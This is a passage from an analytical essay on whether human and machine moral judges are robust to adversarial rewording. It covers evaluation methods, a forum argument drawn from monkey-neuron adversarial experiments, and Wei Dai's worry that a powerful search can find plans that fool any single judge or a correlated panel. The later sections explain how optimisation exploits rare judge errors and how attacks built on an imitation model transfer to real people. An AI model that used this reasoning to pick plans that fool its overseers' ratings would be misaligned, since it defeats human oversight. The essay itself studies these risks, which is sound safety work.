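The first requirement is equal search effort. Suppose every rewording has a 1 percent chance of changing a judge's verdict on a case. A researcher who tries a thousand rewordings on a model will almost certainly find one that works, but if she tries two on a person, the chance is about 2 percent. The model will look much more brittle even though each rewording is equally likely to change either judge's verdict. She should try the same number on each, or use only changes found by testing some other judge. For images, the comparison of people's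 52 percent with a network's 85.3 percent met the second condition. Comparisons between a direct attack on a network and a transferred attack on people meet neither.

The comparison also has to be fair about time. The same number of seconds means very different things to a person and to a computer, so it is more useful to give each judge a quick version of the task and a slow one. People can answer after a glimpse or after a long look, and a language model can answer at once or after writing out its reasoning. Errors that remain in the slow version are better evidence about the concept the judge is using. Repetition also affects people and models differently. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that researchers can repeat many trials with an algorithm without worrying about fatigue.

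From the number of changes after rewording, researchers then need to subtract the number that occur when the same wording is repeated, counted in the same way. To compare individual dilemmas, they need each judge to answer every version several times, because a single reversal may be noise. Human judges also need sessions that are far apart, or they will remember their earlier answers.

Finally, people and machines should judge the same cases, and researchers should report how well the two agree case by case. Estimating this agreement precisely takes more cases than most studies have used. If agreement is 84 percent and chance agreement is 68 percent, kappa is 0.5 and its standard error is roughly √(0.84 × 0.16 / n) / 0.32, where n is the number of cases. With 20 cases, the number of dilemmas in Sauter and Schirmer's survey of people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to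 1. Narrowing it to 0.4 to 0.6 takes about 500 cases.

The cases should also include edits that change the meaning, but it is hard to settle who decides which edits those are. The majority view of participants is a convenient standard, but it treats the majority as right by definition, so it would hide any error that most participants share. Funke and colleagues warn that treating people as the reference point introduces bias. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes testing whether a judge's verdicts meet certain structural conditions, without using a human baseline. This would catch inconsistency but could miss bad values that a judge applies consistently.

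### From monkey neurons to the concept of good

Some people have drawn a much quicker conclusion about moral concepts from the experiment by Guo and colleagues. It appears in a discussion of their paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people often write about AI, under the title *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. One commenter reasons roughly as follows:

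1. Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex are about as easy to mislead as the units of an adversarially trained network.
2. The human cerebral cortex has more or less the same structure everywhere, in the areas for vision, language, movement and planning.
3. So a person's concepts of "good" and "ethical" are about as robust as that person's concepts of "dog" and "snake".
4. People's visual concepts are about as robust as a monkey's.
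5. So a machine could develop a concept of "good" at least as robust as a person's.

Several steps in this argument lack support, though it has the appeal of comparing machines with actual brains instead of an ideal of human judgment. If it were right, part of the alignment problem might be easier than many people fear.

Even if small changes to an image disrupt a monkey's neural responses, that doesn't show that its concept is fragile, and the monkey never had to report what it saw. Another commenter predicted that a macaque given more than 100 milliseconds to look would identify the picture correctly.

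The inference from structure to robustness is even weaker, and the experiment itself provides a counterexample. Adversarial training changes the strengths of a network's connections but not their layout, yet the units of the adversarially trained networks were roughly ten times less sensitive than those of a standard one. Since training can make that much difference to networks of the same design, a uniform cortex doesn't imply uniform robustness. Robustness depends on what each area has learned, and from what. A child who calls a cat a dog usually gets a prompt correction from somebody who can see the cat, but correction about fairness is slower and less consistent.

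It also isn't clear what "about as robust" means when comparing visual and moral concepts. The robustness of a visual concept is measured by how far an attacker may change the pixels. Moral cases have no equivalent scale, since adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse the correct verdict. Even so, the available evidence suggests that people's moral judgments are less robust than their visual ones. People label clear photographs correctly when they have time, but the order in which two dilemmas are presented sways even specialists who have been told to reflect.

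Even if these problems were fixed, the conclusion would be about how robust a machine's concepts are, not what they cover. A machine's concept of "good" could be as stable as a person's and still cover different acts. Reznik and colleagues tested networks trained to resist attacks, and those networks still sorted pictures differently from people.

The same commenter then reversed the argument. The attack on the monkey presumably worked only on that monkey, since people looking at the altered dogs don't see the pressure gauges that its neurons responded to. Similarly, a superintelligence could arrange a woman's surroundings to maximize activity in the "virtue detector" areas of her brain. The result would feel extremely virtuous to her and to nobody else. The commenter concluded that robust value alignment is so hard that "it doesn't even work on humans".

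This version also has gaps. Nobody has located a virtue detector, and the argument relies heavily on the word "presumably". Perturbations designed with monkey neurons made people see monkeys in human faces, and those designed on networks misled many people at once, so an attack on brains can work on more than one person. Making someone *feel* surrounded by virtue also differs from changing what she counts as virtuous. If she learned about the manipulation, she could decide that her feeling was mistaken, just as someone who knows she is wearing tinted glasses can discount the colour of the walls.

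### Judges under a powerful search

The fourth position concerns whether people or machines could safely judge the results of a powerful search, regardless of whether they have the same concepts. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this question in a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, the essay about whether training can remove strange errors from networks.

Dai says that adversarial training requires a description of what the attacker is allowed to do and correct labels for the attacked examples. For photographs, trainers allow small changes to the pixels and assume that the label stays the same. But if the "attacker" is a superintelligence looking for the best way to arrange the world, no such limit applies, and nobody can copy the label from a similar case. The trainers could ask people how good each situation is, but Dai thinks that would be slow and expensive,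 and also "scary if human implementations of human values may already have adversarial examples".

A judge can be reliable in ordinary use but dangerous when a search uses its ratings to select plans. Suppose it wrongly rates one harmful plan in a million as excellent. If it reviews a thousand harmful plans, there is about one chance in a thousand that it makes this mistake at all. If a search generates ten million harmful plans, the judge will rate about ten of them excellent. Because the search selects the plan with the highest rating, it may well choose one of these over a plan that is merely good. This is true whether the judge is a network or a person.

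Adding a second judge helps only if the two make different mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, the probability that a harmful plan fools both is one in a trillion, and the chance of finding such a plan among ten million is about 1 in 100,000. When errors are this rare, kappa is close to the share of one judge's errors that the other also makes, so with a kappa of 0.5, about five of the ten bad plans would fool both. A lack of overlap counts against the idea that two judges have the same concept, but it makes them safer as a pair. The LessWrong commenter wondered whether the quirks of a hundred people would average out. They might, but a search can also target all the judges at once, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their ten networks.

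Dai would rather work out how people can do philosophy reliably, then use the answer to find and correct errors in their values, but he doesn't claim to know how. His "may" is about as strong as the evidence allows. The experiments on moral framing used a few wordings that researchers wrote by hand, and they show that people's moral judgments can go wrong even when nobody searches for the most misleading wording. We don't know how much worse a thorough search could make those judgments.

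People's one accidental protection is that they are slow. Someone who judged one plan a minute for eight hours a day would need about 57 years to judge ten million. But an attacker doesn't have to test every plan on a person. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary against a network that imitated human players, and the adversary then worked on real players.
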